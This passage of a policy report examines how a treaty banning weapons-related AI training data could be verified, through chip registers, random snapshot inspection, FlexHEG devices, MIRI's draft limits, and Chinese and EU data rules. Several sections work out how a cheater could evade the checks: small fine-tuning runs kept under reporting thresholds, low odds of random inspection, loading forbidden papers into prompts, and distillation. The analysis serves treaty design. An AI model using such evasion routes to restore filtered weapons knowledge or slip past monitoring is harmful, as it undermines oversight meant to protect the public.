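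Any government can already test an open-weight model this way. For a closed model, the inspector needs the parameters, since a developer that ran the fine-tuning itself could falsify the results. Xia and colleagues describe a partial solution, a cryptographic system that can prove how well a model predicts text chosen by an auditor without revealing the model's parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving most of the calculation on a 512-token passage took 131 seconds. An inspector might use this system to check that a closed model predicted the listed papers badly, but the result would not show what the model could do after fine-tuning.

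Trial fine-tuning is dangerous because a realistic test would use the forbidden material. If it succeeded, the inspector would have created the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent. Testing with proxy knowledge would be safer but less conclusive. If inspectors used the real material, they would need to work in a sealed facility and destroy the retrained copy afterwards.

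## Compute monitoring: what chips can and cannot reveal about training data

A proof of training data covers only the training that a developer declares. To find undeclared training, inspectors would need compute monitoring, which means tracking AI chips and their use to detect or check training runs. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, so they would struggle to hide such a run from inspectors who knew where the chips were. Adding dangerous knowledge to a finished model takes far less computation, and even a very strict draft treaty published in 2025 would let developers do this without telling anyone.

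### Shavit's three-part design

Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a 2022 large language model) describes a monitoring system with parts on the chip, in the data centre and in the supply chain. Software built into each chip would pause the work at random times, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, and save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The owner would keep the snapshot and the chip would keep a hash of it, so the owner could not alter the snapshot later without detection. The timing would be random because an owner who could predict a pause could swap in a harmless model's weights just beforehand.

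Developers split a large model across many chips, so each snapshot contains only a fragment of the model. Nobody could tell which documents the model had trained on from the fragment, but it would serve as a fingerprint. The developer would have to produce, for every snapshot that inspectors found, the training transcript of a run that led to it. Inspectors would then test the transcript with methods like those of Choi and colleagues, inside a computing cluster that both sides trusted. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

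Inspectors would also need to know which chips exist. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips that were advanced enough. An international body would register each chip as it left the factory and record every later sale. Inspectors would choose chips from the register at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit accepts that a government with unlimited access to a chip could defeat the software on it, but most methods leave physical damage that an inspector could find. A country that did not want foreign inspectors in its data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

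### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Shavit worked out an example for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice what OpenAI used for the larger gpt-oss model. He assumed the world had 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100. The run would need about 38,000 chip-days. A developer that finished it in 30 days would use about 1,270 chips, or one in every 7,900 in the world.

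With a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips would save at least one during the run. The probability *q* that a randomly chosen chip held evidence would therefore be about 0.00012. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one such chip, inspectors would have to check

*n* = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)

chips. For a 90 per cent chance, that is about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. Shavit supposed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so the job would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

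Smaller runs take far more inspections to catch. Under the same assumptions, catching a run of 10²² FLOP would take about 230 million inspections a year, or 23 for every chip in the world. The number also rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips. Random inspection is therefore a reasonable way to look for the largest runs but useless for small ones. Shavit says that his system does not cover small-scale training or the fine-tuning of existing models.

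A snapshot from early in a training run doesn't prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the developer could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises only to catch runs at least twice the limit.

The system would also miss some chips. Hundreds of thousands were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The same kinds of chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish that work from AI training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to keep some chips out of the system, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

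Shavit meant the system to support rules about training data as well as size. One of his examples is checking whether a model's training text includes code for exploiting security flaws. The snapshots would help with this only by forcing the developer to hand over a transcript. Under Shavit's definition, a transcript with the right settings is false only if its data differ from the real data by more than some minimum number of additions and deletions. Some tolerance is hard to avoid because chips never reproduce a run exactly, but a developer who left a few thousand forbidden papers out of the transcript might stay within it.

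### What is available now, and what needs new hardware

Much of Shavit's design depends on features that chips did not have in 2023. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each of the main monitoring methods would take to prepare. They assumed that governments were determined to make the system work and that a capable state was trying to cheat.

| Method | Time to prepare | What it would reveal |
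|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with inspectors counting them | Under a year | Where the declared chips are |
| Satellite images | Under a year | Large buildings, but probably not whether they hold AI chips |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment | That the groups cannot easily share a large training run |
| Seals and packaging that show tampering | 1–5 years | Whether someone has interfered with a chip |
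| Timed signals that locate a chip remotely | 2–4 years | Roughly where a chip is |
| Secure processor fitted beside an existing chip | 1–2 years, plus about a year to produce and fit | What the chip is doing |
| Secure processor built into new chips | 3–5 years, plus over a year to replace old chips | What the chip is doing, more securely |

The methods that governments could use soonest show the number and location of chips. They reveal almost nothing about what the chips are doing, and nothing about which documents a model is learning from. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre need not wait for chips that report their own location, but they still cannot see the training data by looking at the chips.

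Slowing the connections between groups of chips is one of the more promising near-term options. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, which could exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside world. A group could still run a finished model, because text answers take up little bandwidth. Training a very large model across several groups would be difficult, since the chips would have to exchange enormous numbers of weight updates. Inspectors could enforce the limit with network equipment and cameras, without seeing the developer's code.

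This would do little to enforce a rule about data, because 128 chips with fast connections are more than enough for fine-tuning. At their theoretical top speed, 128 H100s could do all the arithmetic for the attack on the Deep Ignorance models in less than two minutes.

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor that accompanies an AI chip and enforces rules set by an international authority. In the version Scher and Thiergart expect first, a sealed box contains both the processor and the AI chip, and destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the box. The processor could count the chip's operations, save snapshots of its memory, compare them with the run the owner had declared, or control which other chips it communicated with. It could also stop the chip when a licence expired. The design is "flexible" because the authority could change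 the rules without replacing the hardware. The proposal in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* to match every public model to a verified training run relies on such devices.

FlexHEG's main attraction for a data rule is that it would not depend on random inspection. A device on every chip could record short fine-tuning runs as well as long pretraining runs, and the authority could demand a transcript of each. This would produce an enormous number of transcripts, most of them from companies adapting models to answer customers' questions. The authority would also have to find existing chips before it could fit devices to them, and each government would have to believe that its rivals had not built a secret weakness into the devices.

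Progress seems to have been slow. A year after Scher and Thiergart's report, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they knew of no significant advance towards secure on-chip monitoring. They expected development to take another two to five years. Fitting the monitoring to existing chips would then take one or two more, if governments were already tracking those chips. Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years falls within the combined range of three to seven. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to begin with registers, cameras and human inspectors.

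### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI. Their November 2025 draft agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The draft's main limits depend on how much computation a training run uses.

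| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, when training an existing model further | Banned |
| Between 10²² FLOP and the ban | Developer reports the run in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |

According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times what the upper limit would allow. They set the limit low because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model. The separate limit on further training is mainly for models that already exist. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and governments could not recall the ones whose weights were public.

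To enforce these limits, the draft would require owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored data centre within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. They would have preferred a lower chip threshold but doubted that governments could enforce one. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a secret data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

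Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can predict this confidently before training. They would limit the amount of computation instead, as a rough substitute that inspectors can measure in advance. Computation is also practical to monitor, because a leading model needs thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies make. Neither reason applies well to weapons knowledge, which a model can learn from a small number of documents.

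The amount of computation used in training becomes a worse guide to a model's ability as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

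The draft therefore also restricts research on making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading a training run over scattered chips, and designing and manufacturing better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. They dislike restricting research and acknowledge that small secret projects would be hard to find.

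### What the draft says about data

Before training a model in the monitored range, developers would have to report all their training data and code. They would give international staff supervised access to the data, on site or through a secure system, with protection against copying. If they refused, the staff could block the run. During training, the staff could also ask for checkpoints. These are almost exactly the powers an inspector would want for enforcing a data rule.

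The draft lists no subjects that developers must leave out of training data. Scher and colleagues suggest that reviewers could search the data for signs that a developer was training a model for dangerous tasks, but the task they mention is automating AI research. Negotiators who wanted to exclude weapons knowledge could add something like Annex B, the list of forbidden material in the illustrative clause, and use the inspectors the draft already provides. They might also need to change the rule that developers in the monitored range can use only approved techniques. The draft counts data curation among the methods of AI development, so a company might have to wait for permission to use a better filter.

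*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, sets the same limits and gives inspectors similar access to data, but it allows a training run to go ahead if the international agency has not replied within 30 days. The agency could extend the deadline, and would often need to if it had to search hundreds of millions of documents for forbidden papers.

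Limits designed for general-purpose AI fit biological models badly. Training the larger Evo 2 model took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban a run of that size even though Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data. The authorities could grant an exemption for medical technology. The largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' study, at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, falls below the draft's monitoring threshold, so a developer could train the same model on every known virus without reporting it.

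### The computation needed to add knowledge back

The longest attack on the Deep Ignorance models gives a rough idea of how much computation a cheat would need. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of biology papers. The same rule of thumb gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about one eight-hundredth of MIRI's monitoring threshold. An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second at the precision Scher and colleagues use for comparison, so one chip at full speed would finish in three and a half hours. Real training is slower, and at about 40 per cent of top speed, as in the original pretraining run, one chip would take between eight and nine hours. O'Brien and colleagues actually used two chips for 17 hours.

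The original pretraining took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, some 1,800 times as much, and so was above the monitoring threshold. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could have examined all 550 billion tokens of the original training data, but they would have had no right to see the papers someone added afterwards.

Larger models need more computation for the same amount of text. The table repeats the calculation for 300 million tokens, assuming every chip runs at full speed.

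| Parameters | FLOP | One H100 | 16 H100s | Share of the monitoring line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours | 13 minutes | 0.12% |
| 70 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 35 hours | 2.2 hours | 1.3% |
| 400 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 8.4 days | 13 hours | 7.2% |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 59 days | 3.7 days | 50% |

The last row is for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest models that anyone can download. Even at that size, the attack would use only half the computation that a developer would have to report. The true figure could be much lower, because many models this large use only some of their parameters for each token.

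For the largest models, memory would be a more serious obstacle than processing power. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, while the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 5.6 terabytes in their usual form. Retraining the whole model at a reasonable speed would require more chips than the draft allows outside monitored data centres. Someone could get round this by training only a small set of added parameters on top of a compressed copy, or by choosing a smaller model.

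These figures are for repeating the attack, which restored only part of the missing knowledge. Nobody has shown that 300 million tokens would have the same effect on a model hundreds of times larger. But an attacker using the 6.9-billion-parameter model could train on about 240 billion tokens before reaching the monitoring threshold. That is enough to go through a library of 25,000 papers about 1,600 times, so they would run out of useful text long before they had to report anything.

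Shavit's random inspections would probably not catch them either. Each of the two chips in the attack would have had about a 7 per cent chance of saving a snapshot in 17 hours. In Shavit's example, inspectors check about 2.3 per cent of the world's chips each year. They would therefore have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a snapshot from this attack within a year, even if both chips were in the register and the attacker did nothing to hide.

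A treaty could set a lower monitoring threshold, but covering this attack would require one near 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in less than three hours. Companies and universities would then have to report a great deal of routine fine-tuning. Shavit points out that people can often do small-scale training on a few gaming chips, and that enforcing rules there would mean policing what individuals do on their own computers. He considers that unacceptable, and Scher and colleagues also reject monitoring consumer computers.

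### What monitoring would add to a data rule

Without compute monitoring, a government could sign a ban on training with listed material, show inspectors a well-filtered public model, and secretly pretrain another on unfiltered data. Monitoring would make that much riskier. Pretraining even one of the small Deep Ignorance models took eight times as many chips as MIRI's draft allows outside declared data centres. A secret run on the scale of a leading commercial model would need thousands of chips, and inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing that they were missing from the register.

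The easier way to cheat would then be to take a filtered model and add the missing material afterwards. Better tamper resistance would help here. Glarou and Jaggi's method, which trains a model against the forbidden text, made restoring medical knowledge take about 20 times more fine-tuning in their largest models. The same increase for a model with 400 billion parameters would raise the compute needed for the attack in the table from 7.2 × 10²⁰ to 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the monitoring line. Nobody has tested the method on a model near that size, and it would not help enough with small models. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, a twentyfold increase would still leave the attack 40 times below the line.

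Exceeding the reporting threshold would also not guarantee detection. The attacker would be legally required to report the run, but 16 H100s in an undeclared building could finish it in about 11 days. Inspectors would need a lower limit on unmonitored chips as well as a more resistant model, but Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could find clusters much smaller than those their proposal would monitor.

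Some breaches would involve no suspicious training. A user could put the forbidden papers in the prompt of a model that had never trained on them, using chips that the owner had declared for running finished models. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify how people use an existing one. Distillation would be almost as hard to catch, since a chip does the same arithmetic whether the training text came from a textbook or from a foreign model trained on the forbidden subject.

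Military laboratories would remain the hardest case. MIRI's draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors, because armies and intelligence agencies may not accept anything else. These checks are sensible for finding training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months, but a state could train a model on its own weapons research at one of these sites using a few chips for a few days.

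## Rules that already reach training data: China and the European Union

China and the European Union already regulate AI training data. China sets numerical limits on prohibited content, but its list covers topics such as subversion, discrimination and privacy, and does not mention weapons knowledge. The EU treats help with weapons as a serious risk but lets companies choose how to reduce it. Neither forbids companies from training models on papers about dangerous pathogens.

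### China's five per cent rule

China regulates chatbots and similar services under the 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes more detailed technical requirements as supporting documents for that regulation. The main one is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, drafted with companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei.

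Before collecting data from a source, a company must assess the content, and it may not collect from the source if more than 5 per cent is "illegal and unhealthy information". It must check again after collecting, and may not train on the source if the share exceeds the same limit. If a source passes both checks, the company must still filter the data using keywords, classifiers and human spot checks.

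Finally, the company tests random samples from the whole collection. People read at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96 per cent must be clean. Software then examines at least a tenth of the collection, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must be clean.

An appendix lists 31 kinds of risky content, of which 29 count towards the 5 per cent limit. Eight of these concern politics and public order, such as inciting people to subvert state power, harming the country's image and promoting terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. A regulator might stretch "endangering national security" to cover a bomb-making manual, but an ordinary virology paper would not fit any category. TC260 told companies to watch for the use of AI to create biological or chemical weapons,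 but attached no limit or test to this advice.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 5 per cent rule and the 31 risks, and its definition of a source includes websites, data suppliers and open datasets. It moves the sampling figures into an appendix of reference methods and drops the chapter containing the advice about weapons.

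The State Administration for Market Regulation classes this standard as recommended, not mandatory. Companies still have a strong reason to follow it, because they have to file their services with the regulator, and TC260's 2024 document called for a safety assessment with each filing. A company could hire someone else to carry out the assessment or do it itself, in which case its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal affairs had to sign the report.

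The 2025 standard also describes how an assessor can check the company's records. The assessor samples at least a tenth of the source-check records and looks at what the company did about sources above the limit. For data the company collected itself, the assessor picks at least 1,000 items and looks for a record of when and where the company got each one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

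### Would these checks find weapons papers?

In the earlier example, a collection of 400 million documents contains 25,000 forbidden papers. A sample of 4,000 documents checked by people would have about a 22 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Even if it included one, the collection would still pass, because the rule allows 160 bad items in a sample of that size.

The software check is more promising. A sample of a tenth of the collection, or 40 million documents, would include about 2,500 of the forbidden papers, and a good classifier could find most of them. But the rule would allow 800,000 bad documents in that sample. A tolerance of 2 per cent may be reasonable for political content, since a few essays probably have little effect on a model's usual answers. It is far too high for technical facts, which a model can learn from a small number of documents.

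Chinese companies therefore already have much of the filtering system a treaty would require. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, which is more than O'Brien and colleagues used to filter biology. To search for weapons knowledge, companies would need a different keyword list, a classifier trained on different examples and a much lower tolerance.

### The weapons clause in China's safety framework

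China's non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (TC260, 2024) asks developers to select training data strictly "to ensure exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", and names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This provision is closer to the illustrative treaty clause than anything else in the official Chinese and EU texts discussed here. The framework also recommends registering AI systems above some threshold of computing power, which would serve part of Annex A's purpose.

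*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, kept the exclusion. The new version also explained the reason more fully. As quoted by China Daily, it warns that broad training datasets may include basic knowledge about these weapons, that some models can also look information up, and that extremists could use either to learn how to make a weapon. TC260 thus recognised that a model with a search tool might supply what the filter had removed, but it still recommended the filter.

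In the clause, "sensitive data" could mean secret weapon designs, which companies are unlikely to have, or large parts of published virology and nuclear physics. Version 1.0 sets no limit like the 5 per cent rule and appoints nobody to check compliance.

Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and some of the resulting rules, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. But the weapons clause has not yet become a binding standard. The national standard on generative AI came out seven months after the first framework and added no weapons category to its list of risks.

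A companion standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652, would be a natural place for one. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft, notes that China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text. If a treaty relied on national standards to implement its rules, the parties would at least have to share the texts with one another.

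TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) mostly discusses newer dangers, such as automated cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. These dangers depend less on particular documents than weapons knowledge does, so filtering training data is a less obvious answer to them.

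### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new models to keep technical documentation on where the training data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

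The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The larger gpt-oss model and all the Deep Ignorance models fall below that line. This threshold makes sense for finding the most capable models, but it would miss many open-weight models that a criminal could retrain.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for companies to comply, and signing it is voluntary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the systemic risks the code covers: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories promise suitable safeguards against these risks, and the code gives filtering and cleaning training data as one example. Its illustration concerns data that could give a model bad habits,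 such as written reasoning that does not match how the model reached its answer, rather than data about weapons.

Filtering is therefore optional under the code, alongside methods such as training a model to refuse and screening its inputs and outputs. A company that shared Jerry Wei's doubts about filtering could comply without removing any papers. But safeguards under the code should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, as far as the risk requires, which gives companies a reason to filter the training data for open-weight models.

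The Act also requires developers, including those of open-source models, to publish a summary of their training content. They use the Commission's template to report the approximate amount of each type of data, the main public datasets, and whether they used licensed data or their users' conversations. For text collected from the web, they list the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content taken from each, with a shorter list for small companies. They also describe how they removed illegal content.

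The summary was designed largely for copyright holders and would be of limited use to a weapons inspector. It might show that a developer had collected text from a scientific publisher's website, but not which papers. Most dual-use biology papers are legal, so the section on illegal content need not mention them. The part on synthetic data is more useful because it covers which other models generated the training text. If the developer answered truthfully, an inspector could learn from it that a filtered model had been trained on an unfiltered model's output.

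Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and other information, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could use these powers to ask a developer how it had filtered biology papers, but it could not fine the developer merely for training on them.

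### How much common ground there is

The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | China's standards for generative AI | China's safety framework | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Recommended, but tied to a compulsory filing | None | The Act is binding; the code is voluntary |
| Material covered | 31 kinds of content, with no category for weapons knowledge | Sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Weapons risks, but no list of forbidden data |
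| Means of checking | Samples taken by the company or an assessor | None specified | Company documents, which the Commission can demand, and tests of the model |
| Enforcement | Review when a company files its service | None | Fines possible since August 2026 |

These rules offer common ground in principle, because both governments accept that a state may tell companies how to handle training data and regard AI help with biological and chemical weapons as a danger. In Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that a Chinese company can go further than the rules require.

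The Chinese and EU rules have much less in common when examined in detail. China has precise tests for other kinds of material, but none for its one clause on dangerous knowledge. The EU has an enforceable law, but it does not ban any weapons data. Sheehan and Singer judge that China wrote its framework mainly for domestic readers, and that the framework does not lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement.

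China's definition of AI risk also includes things that other governments would refuse to put in a treaty. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* points out that version 3.0 of the framework lists illegal information that threatens the state's ideology, and counts supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls among AI's inherent risks. Negotiators would do better to start from the weapons clause alone than from the whole framework.

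Both systems also leave out the models that would matter most in a dispute between states. The Chinese standards cover services offered to the public, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither gives foreign inspectors any access. The rules would therefore contribute almost nothing to a treaty meant to restrain military laboratories, but a treaty aimed at terrorists and criminals could build on them by adding a weapons list to China's sampling procedure and to the EU's documentation.

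### The censorship objection

Most of what outsiders know about enforcement in China concerns politics. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Ball and Hackemann argue that AI safety methods are dual-use, because the same technique can suppress bomb-making instructions or information about a historical event, depending on what its user targets. They consider filtering pretraining data the deepest of these methods. Only a well-funded organisation that controls the training process can use it, but a model cannot repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies the information later. Keyword filters are good at removing particular facts and events, and classifiers can also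 remove whole viewpoints.

Ball and Hackemann point to Chinese companies that, according to the Financial Times, filter out politically problematic text before training. Western models also give somewhat censored answers when prompted in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese state's influence on the text available in that language. They also worry about democracies, and mention the Trump administration's pressure on American companies to change their models.

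A treaty would make some of these problems worse by giving every government a respectable reason to keep a list of forbidden texts, which would have to be partly secret. Ball and Hackemann want many competing models so that people can switch when one hides something, but switching would not help if every developer applied the same list. They also discuss the view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance against censorship, much like the VPNs people use to get around internet controls. Filtering weakens that insurance because a jailbreak is less likely to extract knowledge that was left out of the training data, which is also why filtering is attractive as a defense against terrorists.

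Censors don't need the treaty. China was already requiring companies to filter political content in 2024, with no international agreement on weapons data, and a government can ban foreign models it dislikes. This answers the worry that the treaty would give censors new tools, but the treaty could still make their existing practice look more legitimate.

Negotiators can limit what the treaty permits. Its annex could cover only technical methods and data, such as named families of viruses, and explicitly exclude news, history and political opinion. Adding an entry could require the consent of rival governments, which would make it hard for one of them to add a political subject. Outside auditors could test filtered models for missing knowledge of politics and public health. Ball and Hackemann themselves call for independent audits and better tests of what models suppress, and they do not want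 safety research to stop.

The audits would have to look closely at reporting on disease outbreaks, because it is both related to dangerous biology and politically sensitive. Even the weaker Deep Ignorance filter removed some pandemic-era news by mistake. A government that wanted to hide its handling of an epidemic could set its biology filter a little too broadly and call the result a mistake. Auditors could detect this by comparing how models from different countries answer questions about the same outbreak, but they could not stop a government from keeping a separate political list, as China already does.

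## Would states agree? The Biological Weapons Convention and the US–China talks of 2026

The closest precedent for a treaty on dangerous training data is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Nearly every country has joined it, but it has no inspectors, and one of its founding members violated it on an enormous scale. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold formal talks on AI, but the commitments they have announced so far do not mention training data.

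### A ban without inspectors

The convention bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. It also bans weapons designed to deliver them. The negotiators defined the ban by purpose instead of listing germs, so it covers agents unknown in 1972. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention does not forbid research by name or restrict publication, and Article X gives the parties a right to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes.

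The Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors search its territory, and Western governments did not insist. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and most of its allies thought such weapons had little military value. Inspections would also have been hard to design, since much of the equipment used to make the weapons has ordinary uses. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, recalls that early efforts at control considered restrictions on breweries.

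A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. The first such complaint came in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. A similar procedure for training data could easily produce accusations that nobody can settle.

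The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also did genuine pharmaceutical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

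A secret AI project would be much easier to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme, which needed factories, test sites and a large workforce and still went on for some 15 years before outsiders understood it. Fine-tuning a filtered model on forbidden papers takes a few chips and a small team, and the filtered public version could serve as cover, much as Biopreparat's genuine research did.

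### Attempts to strengthen the convention

From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare the laboratories most relevant to the convention, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and that visitors might learn the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Both objections would be stronger against an AI treaty, because training files are easier to hide than a laboratory and a visitor who copied a model's parameters would have the whole product.

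In 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including ways to verify compliance. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but its work was still unfinished in late November 2026. In a speech to the United Nations in September 2025, Trump promised to lead an international effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Khotcholava (2026) argued that new measures must cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture.

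The convention might allow governments to restrict training data without a new treaty. Article IV obliges each party to prevent anyone on its territory from developing the banned weapons. At the next review conference, due by the end of 2027, the parties could agree that this duty includes keeping weapons knowledge out of published AI models. Lewis would probably prefer this approach, since he thinks governments should amend existing agreements and may never need a separate one for AI. But review conferences decide by consensus, so a single government could block the wording. Some would have a respectable reason to do so, because Article X promises them access to peaceful science, and many developing countries already complain that export controls deny them that access.

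### The US–China talks of 2026

In May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of American motives, saying Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that China's foreign ministry described the agreement in similar words. The quoted passages do not mention training data or define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in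 the Straits Times article, asks whether "incident" would cover a stolen model or a market crash. It is also unclear whether a company would have to report that a model it had already published could help someone make a pathogen.

Trump put limits on this cooperation almost immediately. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the United States would not put the brakes on AI, claimed it was at least a year ahead of China, and said he was "not looking to open it up". Checking training data would require some opening up, even if inspectors saw only the results of a program that examined the files.

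Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned both countries to have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Of these plans, the exchange on testing is the most relevant to a data rule, because if American and Chinese experts agreed on how to measure a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, they would have settled one of the questions an inspector would face.

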